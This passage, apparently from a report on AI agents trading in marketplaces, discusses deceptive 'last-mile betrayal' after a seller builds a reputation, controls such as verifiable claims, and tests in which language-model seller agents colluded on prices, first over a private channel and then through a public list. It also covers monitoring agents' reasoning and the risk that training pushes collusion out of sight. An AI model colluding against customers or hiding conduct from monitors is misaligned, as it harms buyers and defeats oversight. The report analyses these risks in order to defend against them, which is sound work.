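A lasting identity doesn't guarantee an honest record either. A seller could control several buyers and have them report good service. It could also earn a real reputation with twenty honest $10 jobs, then take $5,000 for work it never delivers. Reid and colleagues call this second tactic *last-mile betrayal*. CoopEval supplied accurate histories, so it didn't test forged ones.

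Reid and colleagues present their controls as options that could in principle help, and leave the choice to each organisation. The table compares some of these controls with the experiments in CoopEval and those by Wyse and colleagues.

| Control | Intended effect | Tested in these experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable contracts | Make promises binding | Yes, but without dedicated attackers |
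| Reputation | Let counterparts see past conduct | Yes, with accurate histories only |
| Human approval | Stop a bad commitment before it takes effect | No |
| Cancellation periods and arbitration | Undo or contest an exploitative deal | No |
| Verifiable claims | Prove one fact without revealing others | No |

Verifiable claims could help with the disclosure problem. The camera buyer could prove that it has enough money for a $500 purchase without revealing its $600 ceiling. The seller could then no longer demand to see the budget as evidence that the buyer can pay, but a talkative buyer could still reveal the ceiling in conversation.

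Recourse matters most when an agent can't undo a mistake itself. If an agent buys an overpriced machine, a three-day cancellation period gives its owner time to compare prices. But cancelling a deal can't undo the disclosure of a confidential file. Arbitration is also slow, and an agent can make hundreds of further deals before anyone rules on the first. Cancellation periods burden honest sellers too, since they can't rely on a sale until the period ends.

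### When cooperation harms customers

A mechanism that helps agents cooperate can also help them form a cartel. Suppose four sellers pay $10 per unit for a product, and 100 customers each buy one unit from whoever is cheapest. If all four charge $14, each serves 25 customers and earns $100. A seller that cuts its price to $13.99 gets every customer and earns $399, until the others respond. The sellers face a repeated social dilemma in which "cooperation" means keeping prices high. A contract that fined anyone who undercut the others would remove the temptation, just as the fine for defection did in the prisoner's dilemma, and customers would keep paying a total of $400 above the sellers' cost.

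Anthropic tested a pricing game of this kind with three to eight agents. Each paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that a price war would destroy everyone's margin and offered to coordinate who would serve which customers. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

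Removing the private channel didn't stop the agents from matching one another's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but matching prices aren't enough to prove it, because identical sellers in a competitive market would also charge the same price, close to the wholesale cost. Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the prices were, so the explicit agreements are stronger evidence of collusion than the matching prices.

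There is evidence from real markets that algorithms can raise prices without communicating. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, in which margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms, which weren't language models.

The owners of colluding agents profit from the higher prices, so they have little reason to look for collusion. Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplaces require sellers to monitor their agents' messages and reasoning, and that the marketplaces themselves watch for coordinated price changes across the market. They warn against training agents to avoid whatever the monitor detects, because this could encourage less visible forms of collusion. A marketplace would also need information about sellers' costs, since four sellers that all raise their prices by a dollar may be colluding or may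 be responding to the same price increase from a supplier.
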